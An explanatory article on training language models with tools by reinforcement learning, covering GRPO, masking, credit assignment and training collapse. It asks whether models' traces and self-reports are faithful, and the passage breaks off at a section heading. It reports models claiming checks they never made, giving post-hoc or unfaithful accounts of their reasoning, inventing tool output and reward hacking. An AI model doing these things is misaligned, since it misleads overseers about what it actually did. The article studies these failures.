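# Training language models to solve problems with tools, and what the models report about their own reasoning

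## What is training through tools and environments, and what reports does it produce?

Training through tools and environments, also called agentic reinforcement learning, improves a language model by giving it tasks to carry out with working software, such as a Python interpreter, a search engine or a code repository, and rewarding the attempts that succeed. Models trained this way write about what they are doing while they work, and will explain it afterwards if asked. People read these accounts to find out what the model did and why. But the training mostly rewards results, and a correct result can come with an inaccurate account of how the model got there.

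### One small task, step by step

A language model is a large neural network that takes in text and gives a probability for every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. Software picks a token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the network again. In each run, the network computes long lists of numbers called activations, which vary with the text. Its weights, the numbers that training adjusts, stay fixed while people use the model. Researchers can record all of an open model's activations, but they cannot read them as they would read a sentence.

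Suppose a user asks for the sum of all whole numbers below 1,000 that are divisible by 3 or 5. The model may begin by writing that some numbers, such as 15, are divisible by both and must count only once, and that a short program would be safest. This text is the reasoning trace, or chain of thought. Then the model writes a tool call, which is text in a set format that makes outside software act:

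```
total = 0
for n in range(1000):
    if n % 3 == 0 or n % 5 == 0:
        total += n
print(total)
```

The model cannot run this program itself. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool-using system as a language model plus a harness, the ordinary code around the model that builds its input, calls the tools and keeps the loop running. Here the harness recognises the tool call, pauses the model, passes the program to Python and pastes the printed number, 233168, into the text. The model then continues from there and writes its answer. The Python interpreter and any files it can access make up the environment, the printed number is an observation, and the complete attempt from question to answer is a rollout.

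Reinforcement learning uses many such rollouts. A checker scores each one, and the training algorithm adjusts the weights so that the choices in high-scoring rollouts become more likely. A score that depends only on the final result is called an outcome reward. For example, a rollout that ends in 233,168 could score 1, and one that ends in 266,333, the total when multiples of 15 are counted twice, could score 0. The checker in this example does not process the trace, so a rollout with the right number scores 1 whether its trace is clear, muddled or misleading.

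Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, distinguish training through tools and environments from the older practice of tuning chatbots to human preferences. In the older practice, an episode ends after the model receives one prompt and gives one response, which is then scored. In the agentic version, an episode runs over many steps. At step t, the environment is in state s_t, and the model sees only part of it, the observation o_t. The model takes an action a_t, and the environment moves to a new state s_{t+1} with probability P(s_{t+1} | s_t, a_t). The model can receive a reward at the end or, in some designs, for progress along the way. Zhang and colleagues divide the model's possible actions into plain text, which leaves the environment unchanged, and structured actions, which fetch information or change something in the environment.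 The same network produces both in one stream of tokens.

### From ReAct to o3

The loop of thought, action and observation predates the training. *ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) produced it by prompting Google's PaLM-540B, with no further training. The prompt contained a few handwritten examples, six for the multi-step questions in HotpotQA and three for the fact-checking claims in FEVER. The model continued the pattern by writing a thought about what to look up, searching Wikipedia, receiving a few sentences back and writing another thought. On FEVER, it classified 60.9% of claims correctly with the full loop, 58.9% with actions alone and 56.3% with reasoning alone. On HotpotQA, reasoning alone did slightly better than the full loop, at 29.4% against 27.4%.

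Yao and colleagues also claimed that people could inspect the traces to understand why the model acted as it did. *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) casts doubt on this. It found that GPT models did as well or better in a text-based game called ALFWorld when their prompts contained weaker or irrelevant guidance. So the task-specific reasoning in the examples was probably not what made those prompted agents succeed.

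Schick, Dwivedi-Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Toolformer*, moved tool use from the prompt into the weights. They had GPT-J, a model with 6.7 billion parameters, insert candidate tool calls into ordinary web text, ran every call, and kept a call only if

L⁻ − L⁺ ≥ τ.

L⁺ is the model's error in predicting the words that follow when it has both the call and its result. L⁻ is the smaller of two errors, one without any call and one with the call but no result, and τ is a threshold. The team then trained the model further on the text with the remaining calls included. In one sample sentence about 400 out of 1,400 participants, the trained model writes a calculator call where the percentage belongs, receives 0.29 and continues with "29%". The main attraction was that the model could learn this without human labels for each call. The criterion was narrow, however, because a call counted as useful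 if it made the next few words easier to predict, whether or not it helped to finish a task. The model was also limited to one call per input in the tests.

Reinforcement learning instead rewards the model for completing the task. WebGPT, a web-browsing model from 2021, combined it with imitation of people. In *Agentic Tool Use in Large Language Models*, Hu, Zhong and colleagues (2026) date its wider adoption for tool use to 2024 and after. They say the shift came because fixed examples gave models too little practice in exploring and recovering from errors. Among the systems they cover, ReTool used reinforcement learning to teach a model when a tool was worth calling, and Search-R1 applied it to reasoning and search together.

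The approach reached a widely used product in April 2025, when OpenAI (2025) announced that it had trained o3 and the smaller o4-mini by reinforcement learning to use tools and to reason about when to use them. For example, a model asked how California's summer energy use will compare with last year's can search for utility data, write Python to build a forecast, draw a graph and explain the result, changing course as information comes in. The system card, a safety document that OpenAI (2025) published the same day, describes the models as using tools "in their chains of thought". The software developer Simon Willison remarked at the time that this was new, although tool use itself was familiar. He also highlighted a result from the card: on a test of facts about people, o3 had a hallucination rate of 0.33, against 0.16 for its predecessor o1, because it made more claims overall, right and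 wrong. The test does not measure how accurately a model describes its own work, but the result is a reason not to assume that better problem-solving makes everything a model writes more reliable.

By late 2026, tool-using models do work that takes a skilled person hours. OpenAI estimates in *Research acceleration* that its agents' unaided success rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October on research tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. The models' judgement lags behind. When METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, had models design new evaluations, its staff found none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarizes reporting by MIT Technology Review.

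### Three kinds of report

A reader who wants to know how a model solved a problem may have the reasoning trace, a log or summary of its actions, and a retrospective report, which is the model's answer when asked afterwards how it reached the result. These sources arise in different ways, and each needs different evidence to confirm or refute it.

The reasoning trace comes before the action or answer it concerns. Yao and colleagues treat a written thought as a special kind of action that does not affect the environment and returns no observation. A reader can therefore check whether the next action fits the trace, but has no other outside event to compare it with. To learn whether the trace affected the answer, researchers have to alter it. They cut it short, replace a step or insert an error, then let the model continue and see whether the answer changes. ReAct already offered a practical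 version of this, in which a person edits the agent's thoughts mid-task to correct its behaviour.

Researchers with access to the network can also compare a trace with the activations. They can train a probe, a simple classifier that reads one piece of information from the activations, such as which tool the model is about to call. If the probe succeeds, the information is present, but the network may not be using it. With steering, researchers go further and add a chosen vector to the activations while the model runs to see whether its behaviour changes.

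Outsiders often lack access to the reasoning traces needed for such tests. OpenAI's interface for developers, for example, offers "reasoning summaries", which describe the trace. If a summary is misleading, the trace itself may be misleading or the summary may misrepresent it.

The log is the most straightforward evidence of the three. In the example above, it contains the five lines of Python and the number they returned. The harness records these as they happen, so they do not depend on the model's description. Anyone can rerun the program or check the files in the environment to see whether an edit took place. A log can have gaps if the harness does not record everything, and it does not show why the model acted as it did. In the example, the log alone cannot show whether the model wrote a loop because it had considered the overlap at 15 or because its training data contained many similar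 loops.

A model's own summary of its actions ("I ran the tests and they passed") is a claim, even though it looks like a log entry. Readers can check it against the log, usually line by line. Such summaries matter more as the work gets longer. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO* reports Anthropic's claim that its model Fable 5.2 coordinated more than 1,000 subagents, helper copies that take on parts of a job, for eight days to write a working operating system. Hardly anyone will read the full log of a project like that, so most people will rely on the summary.

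A retrospective report is the hardest to check. Suppose the user asks the model how it found 233,168, and it replies that it added the multiples of 3 to the multiples of 5 and subtracted the multiples of 15. That method is valid, but the log contains a loop that tests each number once and subtracts nothing, so the report is wrong. The log can't be used to check a report of, for example, why the model chose Python over working by hand. For that, the researcher must again rely on interventions and activations.

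When the model answers such a question, it works from the text of the conversation, including its own trace and code if the harness has kept them. Another model or a person could read the same text and write an equally good explanation. A correct retrospective report is therefore evidence of self-knowledge only if it contains something that an outside reader could not have worked out from the transcript.

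### Understanding, intuition and post-hoc narration

A report is faithful if it states what actually produced the answer or action. A faithful report need not be accurate, and an accurate one need not be faithful. In the subtraction story, the mathematics was sound, but the report was an unfaithful account of that rollout. Yao and colleagues sorted a sample of HotpotQA rollouts by hand and found made-up facts or reasoning in the traces behind 6% of ReAct's correct answers and 14% of the correct answers from reasoning alone. Those traces were inaccurate, but they may still have been faithful if the model used the made-up content to reach the right answer.

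Three explanations compete when a model gives a good account of its work, and each predicts something that an experimenter can look for.

Understanding here means a grasp of the operative factors or the procedure that the model can state correctly and use on changed cases. We can test this by changing the divisors to 3 and 7, which changes the overlap from multiples of 15 to multiples of 21 and the total to 214,216. A model that states the new overlap in advance and then gets the correct total has understood the procedure. If it keeps talking about multiples of 15, it has reproduced a familiar explanation. Success on the new case doesn't show how the model solved the original. That puzzle is a common programming exercise with its answer on many web pages, so a model could understand the method and still have recalled 233,168.

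Intuition here means a decision that forms inside the network without written steps. The term doesn't imply feeling. Evidence for intuition would be a correct answer when the model can't write a trace or use tools, or a probe that predicts the model's choice from its activations before the trace mentions it. The evidence is much stronger if steering along the probe's direction then changes the choice. An intuitive decision may be very good, and the model may or may not be able to describe what it is based on.

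Post-hoc narration is a plausible account that the model writes after its decision is fixed and that played no part in producing the decision. An account is more likely to be post-hoc narration if the decision can be detected before the account begins and rewriting the account doesn't change the decision. Another sign is that the account omits something that affected the answer. Suppose an experimenter hides the number 233168 in a comment in one of the files, and the model answers correctly with the comment and wrongly without it. This comparison shows that the comment made the difference, but the model's explanation mentions only careful addition.

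None of these tests is conclusive alone. If a researcher inserts an error into a trace and the answer stays correct, the model may not have used the trace, or it may have noticed the error and corrected it. A model that did not need a trace for an easy sum may also need one for a harder sum.

These explanations can also be true at the same time. A model may choose Python by intuition, afterwards give a reason that played no part in the choice, and still understand the program it writes. For example, it might end the task by writing that it chose Python because mental arithmetic is error-prone, that it looped over every number below 1,000, and that it confirmed the total by a second method. The log shows the loop but no second calculation, so unless the trace contains one, the model made up the confirmation. The stated reason for choosing Python may be faithful or may be narration, and only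 an experiment on the model could determine which.

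## How does the training work, step by step?

Each round of training generates rollouts, scores them and updates the model's weights. Most of the published detail about these steps comes from experiments on Qwen, a family of open models from the Chinese company Alibaba.

### From task to score

Jin, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Search-R1*, trained models to answer factual questions with a search engine. Each rollout in their training runs as follows:

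1. The harness puts a question into a prompt that tells the model how to mark its reasoning, its search queries and its final answer.
2. The model generates text, one token at a time, until it finishes a query, finishes an answer or stops writing.
3. If the new text contains a query, the harness runs the search, appends the results between two markers and lets the model continue.
4. If the new text contains an answer, the rollout ends.
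5. If it contains neither, the harness appends the words "My action is not correct. Let me rethink." and lets the model try again.
6. The harness also ends the rollout once the model has used up a fixed number of actions.

A checker then scores the result. The fifth step inserts a first-person sentence that the model didn't write, so even a complete rollout can contain text that looks like the model's own but isn't.

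Cheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Thinking Models to Reason with Tools*, apply the states, actions and observations of reinforcement learning to a model that can run Python. They define the state at turn n as

s_n = (x, H_n, E_n).

Here x is the task, H_n is the text so far, and E_n is the condition of the Python session, including any variables that earlier code has set. The action a_n is either a stretch of reasoning or a piece of code. Code produces an observation o_n, such as a printed number or an error message, and the next state is

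s_{n+1} = (x, H_n ⊕ a_n ⊕ o_n, E_{n+1}),

where ⊕ means "with this appended". When the model gives its answer or runs out of turns, the complete text y receives a single reward, r(x, y).

### The objective

Training aims to raise the average reward. Neural network training normally calculates how a small change in each weight would change the score, but that calculation can't run through a search engine or a Python interpreter. Policy-gradient methods avoid this problem by using only the probabilities that the model assigned to its own tokens. They make each token more or less likely in proportion to its advantage, which measures how much better the rollout did than expected.

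*DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced a simple way to calculate advantages, called group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), and used it to train a model on mathematics without tools. For each task x, the model produces a group of G rollouts, y_1 to y_G, which receive rewards r_1 to r_G. The advantage of rollout i is its reward minus the group's mean, divided by the group's standard deviation:

Â_i = (r_i − mean(r)) / std(r).

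The algorithm then adjusts the weights to increase

J(θ) = E[ (1/G) Σ_i (1/|y_i|) Σ_t { min(ρ_{i,t} Â_i, clip(ρ_{i,t}, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) Â_i) − β D_{i,t} } ].

The symbols mean the following:

- θ stands for the model's weights. Reinforcement learning calls the model with these weights a policy.
- E is the average over tasks and over the groups of rollouts that the model produces for them.
- (1/G) Σ_i averages over the G rollouts in a group. (1/|y_i|) Σ_t averages over the tokens of rollout i, whose length is |y_i|.
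- ρ_{i,t} is the probability that the model now gives to token t of rollout i, divided by the probability it gave when it wrote that token. The ratio starts at 1 and moves as the weights change.
- clip(ρ_{i,t}, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) is the same ratio, held between 1 − ε and 1 + ε. The number ε is small, for example 0.2.
- D_{i,t} is a penalty for drifting away from a reference model, usually a copy saved before this training. If q is the reference model's probability for the token divided by the current model's, then D = q − ln q − 1. The penalty is zero when the two models agree and positive otherwise.
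- β sets the strength of that penalty. *DeepSeekMath* used 0.04, and some later work on tools uses 0.001 or leaves the penalty out.

Clipping limits how far one batch of rollouts can move the model. Suppose a token had a probability of 0.20 when the model wrote it, and ε is 0.2. In a successful rollout, J rises as the token's probability increases to 0.24, then levels off. In a failed rollout, J rises as the probability falls to 0.16.

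### Four rollouts with numbers

The sum from the last section, of all whole numbers below 1,000 that are divisible by 3 or 5, is 233,168. Suppose the model makes four attempts at it.

| Rollout | What the model does | Answer | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Runs a correct loop, then claims a second check that it never made | 233,168 | 1 | +1.73 |
| B | Adds the multiples of 3 to the multiples of 5, counting multiples of 15 twice | 266,333 | 0 | −0.58 |
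| C | Runs a loop that includes 1,000 itself | 234,168 | 0 | −0.58 |
| D | Runs the same correct loop as A, then miscopies the result | 233,186 | 0 | −0.58 |

The mean reward is 0.25. One reward is 0.75 above it and three are 0.25 below it, so the squared differences add up to 0.75. Dividing by the four rollouts gives a variance of 0.1875, and its square root, the standard deviation, is 0.433. A's advantage is therefore 0.75 / 0.433, or about +1.73, and the other three get −0.25 / 0.433, or about −0.58. *Klear-Reasoner* (2025) gives this version of the standard deviation. Some statistics software divides by three instead of four, which would give advantages of +1.5 and −0.5.

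GRPO gives every token in a rollout the same advantage. In A, the loop gets +1.73, but so do any filler words and the false claim of a second check. The loop in D is just as good, but its tokens get −0.58 because of a later copying error. If the rollouts are equally long, the loop that A and D share gets a net push of about +1.15, and a phrase that appears in all four gets about zero. The training signal thus comes from differences between rollouts. Over thousands of tasks, useful steps should appear more often in successful rollouts than in failed ones, while the effects on useless phrases should mostly cancel out. However, a useless phrase is still reinforced if it occurs more often in successful rollouts.

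If all four rollouts had scored 1, or all four 0, every reward would equal the mean, so every advantage would be zero. The model would learn nothing about the task from that group, and only the penalty term would still act, pulling the model back towards the reference. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a collection of practical lessons from reinforcement learning, warns that a loss near zero doesn't show that training has finished, because groups with equal rewards can also cause it and because advantages within a group always add up to zero. One remedy for equal rewards is to train on the tasks where the model's results vary most. *RAGEN* (2025) did this in a grid-navigation game called FrozenLake, with an older algorithm than GRPO. Keeping the most varied 75% of tasks delayed the collapse of training from step 100 to step 140, and keeping 50% prevented it.

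Dividing by the standard deviation also gives rare successes more weight. For rewards of 0 and 1, a success gets an advantage of √((1 − p)/p), where p is the share of rollouts that succeed. This advantage is 1 when two of four rollouts succeed and 7.9 when one of 64 does. Training therefore reinforces a lucky guess on a very hard task much more strongly than a solid solution to a task of medium difficulty. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, mentions a proposal to drop the division. But rare successes on hard tasks would then lose this extra weight, and they may be just what the model should learn from.

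### Why tool outputs stay out of the update

A rollout contains both the model's text and text returned by tools. If the algorithm treated them alike, a high score would also make the model more likely to write search results itself. *What Broke & Why* lists treating them alike as a common mistake when people first train over several turns.

A mask fixes this by giving each token a value of 1 if the model wrote it and 0 if it came from a tool. The sum over tokens in J skips the tokens marked 0, and the length |y_i| counts only the model's own tokens. The tool output stays in the context, so it still influences everything the model writes afterward.

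Jin and colleagues measured the effect of the mask on a Qwen2.5 model with 7 billion parameters. The model trained with the mask answered an average of 43.1% of questions exactly right across seven datasets, compared with 34.3% for the model trained without it, which did worse on all seven. The mask also matters for honesty, because training without it rewards the model for producing text that looks like an observation.

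### Search-R1 and ReTool

Both of these systems use proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the algorithm that GRPO is based on, in their main experiments. PPO uses the same clipped ratio as GRPO but calculates advantages differently. A second network, the value function, estimates at each token how much reward is still to come. The advantage depends on how what actually happens compares with that estimate, so tokens in the same rollout can have different advantages. GRPO doesn't need the second network because it compares each rollout's reward with the group's mean instead.

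Search-R1 starts directly with reinforcement learning. Jin and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 models of 3 and 7 billion parameters on questions from Natural Questions and HotpotQA. The search engine returned three passages per query from a 2018 copy of Wikipedia. The reward was 1 if the final answer matched the reference answer and 0 otherwise, with no separate reward for good queries or formatting. The best 7B model got 43.1% right, compared with 27.6% for the same model after reinforcement learning on the same questions without search, and 30.4% for a standard method that looks up passages once before answering.

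Jin and colleagues also ran the training with GRPO. The models improved faster at first than with PPO, but after many steps the reward collapsed, which did not happen with PPO. They call the final results comparable. GRPO scored about one point higher than PPO for three of the four models, but it reached only 35.0% for the fourth, which had the best PPO result.

In *ReTool*, Feng, Huang and colleagues (2026) taught a model to use Python for competition mathematics, with a supervised stage before the reinforcement learning. They collected written solutions to mathematics problems and filtered them using human experts and the model DeepSeek-R1. They then automatically replaced hand calculations in the solutions with code and its output. They discarded rewritten solutions with a faulty format or a wrong final answer, and trained Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct to imitate the rest.

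In the reinforcement learning stage, the harness runs each block of code in a sandbox (a closed-off environment) and returns the output or error message, until the model puts a final answer in a box. A correct answer scores +1 and any other answer scores −1. Feng and colleagues gave no reward for code that runs because they wanted to avoid reward hacking, in which a model scores well without doing the task as intended. They masked the interpreter's output, as in Search-R1, and left out the penalty for drifting from the reference model.

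On AIME 2024, a set of problems from a US school mathematics competition, the original model scored 26.7%. The supervised stage raised its score to 40.9%, and 400 steps of reinforcement learning then raised it to 67.0%. Feng and colleagues also trained a comparison model without the interpreter, which reached 40.0% after 1,080 steps. ReTool also changed how the model wrote and repaired code, which the next section covers.

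### What a supervised start contributes

Reinforcement learning can only strengthen what the model already does at least occasionally. If no rollout contains a tool call, the algorithm has no successful calls to reward. This problem occurs in strong reasoning models. Cheng and colleagues gave Python to Qwen3-30B-Thinking, a model that had already learned to reason at length in words, and found that it made an average of 0.00 calls per rollout on a hard mathematics test. Its accuracy dropped from 66.0% without the tool to 58.0% with it.

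A supervised stage solves this by training the model to predict example rollouts from a stronger "teacher" model. Cheng and colleagues compared two teachers with almost the same accuracy. GPT-OSS-120B wrote many short snippets that built on each other, and MiniMax-M2.7 wrote fewer, longer programs that each started from scratch. A 4B student learned better from the short snippets. When trained on the long programs, it made only 1.2 calls per problem and its responses were almost twice as long. They also found that it was better to train on problems the teacher solved more often with Python than without.

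The supervised stage can also make a model worse at solving problems without tools. After training only on rollouts with tools, the 4B student's accuracy without them fell from 54.3% to 34.1%. It had learned to work by writing code and receiving results, so when there was no interpreter it still wrote programs, made up their output and continued from there, even though every tool result in its training examples was real. In 44% of cases it ran out of space before finishing. Mixing in examples of reasoning without tools brought accuracy back up to 49.0%.

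Developers also have to choose how long to continue the supervised stage. Cheng and colleagues started reinforcement learning from versions of a 30B model that had gone through the examples 1, 8 and 16 times. Only the version with 8 passes trained stably. After one pass, the model called tools often but badly, and reinforcement learning amplified this. The version with 16 passes scored higher on single attempts than the one with 8, but it collapsed too. They think it had begun to copy quirks of the teacher. They recommend using pass@k and the length of rollouts to decide when to stop, since pass@k shows whether the model can still find correct solutions by trying different approaches.

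The full method combines these choices with difficult problems and a simple outcome reward. After this training, the 4B model scored 96.7% on AIME 2025 with Python, and the 30B model scored 99.2%. Before it, they scored 82.5% and 88.8% without tools.

Some methods skip the supervised stage. *In-Context Reinforcement Learning for Tool Use in Large Language Models* (Ye, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) instead puts worked examples into the prompt during reinforcement learning. The prompt starts with three examples, drops to two and ends with none. This saves the work of building a large set of example rollouts, but the method still uses demonstrations, which GPT-5.2 wrote. Search-R1 had already skipped the supervised stage in March 2025, as had *ReSearch*, using GRPO, in the same month.

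The reported gains also call for some caution. Ye and colleagues' 7B model averages 49.1% on five question-answering datasets, against 38.2% for Search-R1. But the Search-R1 numbers are the ones Jin and colleagues published for their weaker 7B model, which searched the 2018 copy of Wikipedia. Their better 7B model averages 41.6% on the same datasets. Ye and colleagues describe using live Google results, so part of the remaining gap may come from the search engine. Their comparison with ReTool has a similar problem, because the scores they list for it under an 8B model, 67.0% and 49.3%, are the ones Feng and colleagues reported for a 32B model. The method also seems fragile. Accuracy on the TriviaQA dataset was 75.4% when training went straight from two examples to none, but 20.8% when it included a stage with one example in between.

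### How rewards for format and tool use go wrong

A reward for the final answer gives a model little information about which tool to use or what input to give it. *ToolRL* (Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues, 2025) argues that matching answers is too coarse a signal, and introduces more detailed rewards for choosing and applying tools. The trained models did 17% better than the original ones and 15% better than models with supervised training only. Extra rewards can help, but they also give the model something to optimise besides the final answer.

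Ye and colleagues' reward shows how this can happen. Correctness counts for 80% of it and format for 20%. The format score starts at 1 and loses, for example, 0.15 if the model marks no reasoning and 0.1 if it never searches. Suppose a group has four correct rollouts, and one of them answers from memory without searching. It scores 0.98, and the others score 1.00. GRPO divides each score's distance from the group mean by the standard deviation, which is also tiny here, so the three rollouts that searched get +0.58 and the one that didn't gets −1.73. This pushes the model as strongly as the difference between right and wrong answers did in the earlier example. When the answers in a group are all right or all wrong, a small bonus can determine which rollouts are reinforced, and here it teaches the model to search when it doesn't need to. The penalty for unmarked reasoning similarly pushes the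 model to write a trace, whatever the trace contains.

Cheng and colleagues did not reward tool use directly. They say the weight of such a reward is hard to tune and the reward may encourage reward hacking. Instead, they chose problems at the level of the International Mathematical Olympiad that are so laborious to solve in words alone that code has an obvious advantage. This seems the better approach where such problems exist, because using a tool then increases the model's reward only when the tool helps.

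### Tasks built from failures

A fixed set of tasks gets less useful as a model improves, because more groups end in four successes and the remaining tasks may have little to do with the model's current mistakes. In *SENTINEL*, Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026) use failed rollouts to make new tasks during training. They tested this on Tau2-Bench Retail, a simulated shop in which an agent handles cancellations, exchanges and returns.

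The model in training is called the Solver. After every 12 batches of rollouts, a component called the Controller uses a language model to compare failed rollouts with the correct tool calls and describe recurring errors. For instance, the Solver might often pick the wrong version of a product when several have similar names. Another component, the Proposer, then writes tasks that provoke this error, such as an order with several near-identical items. It first finds a sequence of tool calls that works in the simulated shop, then writes a customer request to fit it, so every new task has a solution. Each round adds at most ten tasks.

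The Solver trains on these tasks with GRPO, using eight rollouts per task. The software discards any group whose rollouts all score 0 or all score 1. To earn the main reward, the Solver must leave the shop's database in the correct state and give the customer the required information. Wang and colleagues subtract 0.5 if the Solver changes an order without first confirming the customer's identity, 0.15 each time it repeats an identical tool call, and smaller amounts for malformed calls and excessive length.

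On a 4B Qwen3 model, this raised the success rate from 66.4% to 74.9%, while reinforcement learning on a general set of tasks raised it to 69.0%. The gap was wider when the model first went through supervised training, which by itself brought the rate to 74.3%. Reinforcement learning on general tasks then lowered the rate to 68.1%, while tasks built from failures raised it to 78.1%. Wang and colleagues suggest that the general tasks may have led the model to repeat calls in loops or exploit flaws in the reward. These results come from one small model in one simulated shop. The method also finds only weaknesses that show up during training, so it may never create a task for a rare error.

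### Which step deserves the credit?

In the four-rollout example, D failed because of its last step, but the correct loop before it was penalized too. This problem gets worse as rollouts get longer. Cheng and colleagues allow up to 128 tool calls in their tests, and a single score at the end of such a rollout can't show whether call 12 or call 90 determined the result. Researchers call this the credit assignment problem. According to *Learning CLI Agents with Structured Action Credit under Selective Observation* (2026), which trains agents to use a command line, it is much less settled for multi-turn interactions than for single responses.

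The obvious remedy is to score each step, and *DeepSeekMath* already described a version of GRPO that does this. A second model rates every reasoning step, the algorithm normalises the ratings across the group, and each token's advantage is the sum of the normalised ratings from its own step onwards. If a rollout has three steps with normalised ratings of +0.5, −1.0 and +1.2, their tokens get advantages of +0.7, +0.2 and +1.2. An early step thus gets credit for what it leads to, and a later step isn't blamed for an earlier mistake. In *DeepSeekMath*'s experiments on mathematics, scoring each step worked better than giving a single score at the end.

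Scoring each step works for tool use only if the scores are good. *What Broke & Why* reports that naive rewards for every turn can make a tool-using agent up to 14 percentage points worse, because they may reward turns that look active but don't help. One model took 56 wordy turns and got no actions right before the rewards were recalibrated, and took 28 turns and got every action right afterwards.

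Other methods try to get more information out of the environment. *Learning CLI Agents with Structured Action Credit under Selective Observation* describes several. GiGPO looks for states that different rollouts share and compares what the model did next in each. GTPO bases its turn-level rewards on the results of running code. The paper's own method, A³, uses the syntax of the commands to divide up the credit and needs no additional model. *Turn-PPO* (2025) instead returns to PPO and estimates an advantage for each whole turn. Each of these methods depends on something that not every task provides, such as states that recur or actions with a structure that software can analyse.

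### Why multi-turn training collapses

In training over many turns, the reward often climbs for a while, then suddenly drops and doesn't recover. *Turn-PPO* describes such collapses with GRPO, especially when a Qwen3 model reasoned at length in a simulated web shop. Several changes intended to fix GRPO, including more varied training batches, didn't prevent them. *RAGEN* found that the spread of rewards and the randomness of the model's choices often fluctuate before performance falls. Once the size of the weight updates suddenly jumps, training usually doesn't recover.

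One cause is the text that tools return, which *SimpleTIR* (2025) found can differ greatly from anything the model would write itself. After such text, the model writes more erratically and produces tokens to which it had given a very low probability. Its output then becomes part of the context for the next turn, so the drift builds up. In one rollout, the first turn was normal, the second and third contained unlikely tokens, and the fourth was nonsense.

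Such tokens are dangerous because they can make the ratio ρ large. If a token's probability rises from 0.0001 to 0.001, the ratio is 10. The clipping in J limits a large ratio when the advantage is positive. When the advantage is negative, the minimum is the unclipped value, here 10 × (−0.58), so one such token in a failed rollout can dominate the update. To address this, *SimpleTIR* filters out problematic rollouts before the update.

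Software differences can have a similar effect. Usually one program generates the rollouts quickly and another calculates the updates, and the two may give the same token slightly different probabilities. In Cheng and colleagues' experiment, this mismatch was about five times larger for the model with 16 passes of supervised training than for the one with 8. After the first update on a batch of rollouts, the model also differs from the version that generated them. Training collapsed when the researchers made four updates from each batch and became stable when they made only one.

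*Why Multi-Step Tool-Use Reinforcement Learning Collapses and How Supervisory Signals Fix It* (2026) points to a different cause. Plain reinforcement learning can change how the model uses control tokens, the markers that open and close tool calls, so much that the calls no longer work. Alternating reinforcement learning with supervised training was more stable than applying both at once. These explanations are compatible, and no single remedy has been shown to work across models and tasks.

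### The reward does not check the reasoning

All these methods improve the search for rollouts that score well. In Search-R1 and ReTool, as in the sum example, the checker scores only the final answer. SENTINEL's checker also tests whether the agent gave the customer the right information, but the agent's reasons for its actions don't affect the main reward.

Cheng and colleagues describe a case in which Qwen3-30B-Thinking was counting arrangements and derived 75.625, which can't be right because a count must be a whole number. The model then wrote a program that contained the same mistaken assumptions. The program rounded the result down, and the model answered 75. The correct answer was 88, so the rollout would score 0. If the correct answer had happened to be 75, a rollout with the same reasoning would have received the full score.

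Training on outcome rewards makes false steps rarer when they lead to wrong answers, because those steps appear more often in failed rollouts. It doesn't correct false statements that don't affect the answer. The false claim in rollout A received the same +1.73 as the code that found the answer. A real check would have received no more, and because it would have used more tokens, it could have scored lower under a reward that penalises length.

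## What do models do differently after this training?

After reinforcement learning with tools, models solve more problems. In most published measurements, they also write less and call their tools more often, sometimes without needing to. Some of these changes may come from the supervised stage that precedes the reinforcement learning, or from having a tool. To separate these causes, researchers have to test the model at each stage, with and without the tool.

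### Where the extra accuracy comes from

Feng and colleagues, who built ReTool, and Cheng and colleagues both report accuracy at several stages, which the table gives as the percentage of problems solved. HMMT is a mathematics tournament at Harvard and MIT, and BeyondAIME is a set of problems harder than those in AIME.

| Model | Test | Original model | Original model with the tool | After the supervised stage, with the tool | After reinforcement learning, with the tool | After reinforcement learning, without the tool |
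|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feng and colleagues, 32B | AIME 2024 | 26.7 | – | 40.9 | 67.0 | – |
| Feng and colleagues, 32B | AIME 2025 | 11.9 | – | 34.5 | 49.3 | – |
| Cheng and colleagues, 4B | HMMT 2025 | 68.8 | 58.3 | 82.5 | 86.7 | 71.3 |
| Cheng and colleagues, 4B | BeyondAIME | 54.3 | 50.3 | 53.3 | 71.3 | 58.5 |

Access to a tool did not help the original 4B model. When Cheng and colleagues gave it Python, its accuracy fell by 10.5 points on HMMT and by 4 points on BeyondAIME, where it made only 0.07 calls per attempt. So the model's later gains come from training.

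Which stage contributed more depends on the test. For the 4B model, the supervised stage brought most of the improvement on HMMT, but on BeyondAIME it brought 3 points and reinforcement learning brought 18. For ReTool, reinforcement learning added more than the supervised stage on AIME 2024 (26 points against 14) but less on AIME 2025 (15 against 23). The 4B model's supervised scores come from the best mixture of examples that Cheng and colleagues tested, which may not be the exact version they then trained with reinforcement learning. Even so, reinforcement learning does not account for the whole gain of either system.

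Feng and colleagues also compared ReTool with a text-only model. ReTool scored 27 points higher on AIME 2024 and about 13 points higher on AIME 2025, after fewer than half as many training steps. The text-only model had its own supervised stage, on solutions without code, so both models went through both stages and the gap measures what the tool adds to the whole process.

The last column of the table separates what the model learned from what the tool does for it at test time. Across five tests, Cheng and colleagues' 4B model gained on average 14.0 points over the original model with Python and 3.5 points without it. Their 30B model gained 14.8 points with Python and 5.7 without. The part of the improvement that remains without the tool may come from extra practice in mathematics, since the supervised examples included solutions in words alone. But on APEX 2025, a set of Olympiad problems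 that most open models fail, the 30B model went from 0% to 16.7% with Python and still scored 0% without it.

The text-only gains depended on mixing in examples without tools, because supervised training on tool rollouts alone badly damaged the models' ability to solve problems in text. On BeyondAIME, the full method raised text-only scores above their level before training. The only text-only decline was on AIME 2025, where the 4B model fell from 82.5% to 79.2%.

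The models also improved in other subjects, although the training used only mathematics. The 4B model's score rose from 27.5% to 42.0% on FrontierScience, which requires scientific computation, and the 30B model's score rose from 61.5% to 73.2% on the programming test LiveCodeBench. The original models had no tool in this comparison, so the gains could come from the training, from access to Python, or from both.

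### Shorter solutions, earlier code and repairs

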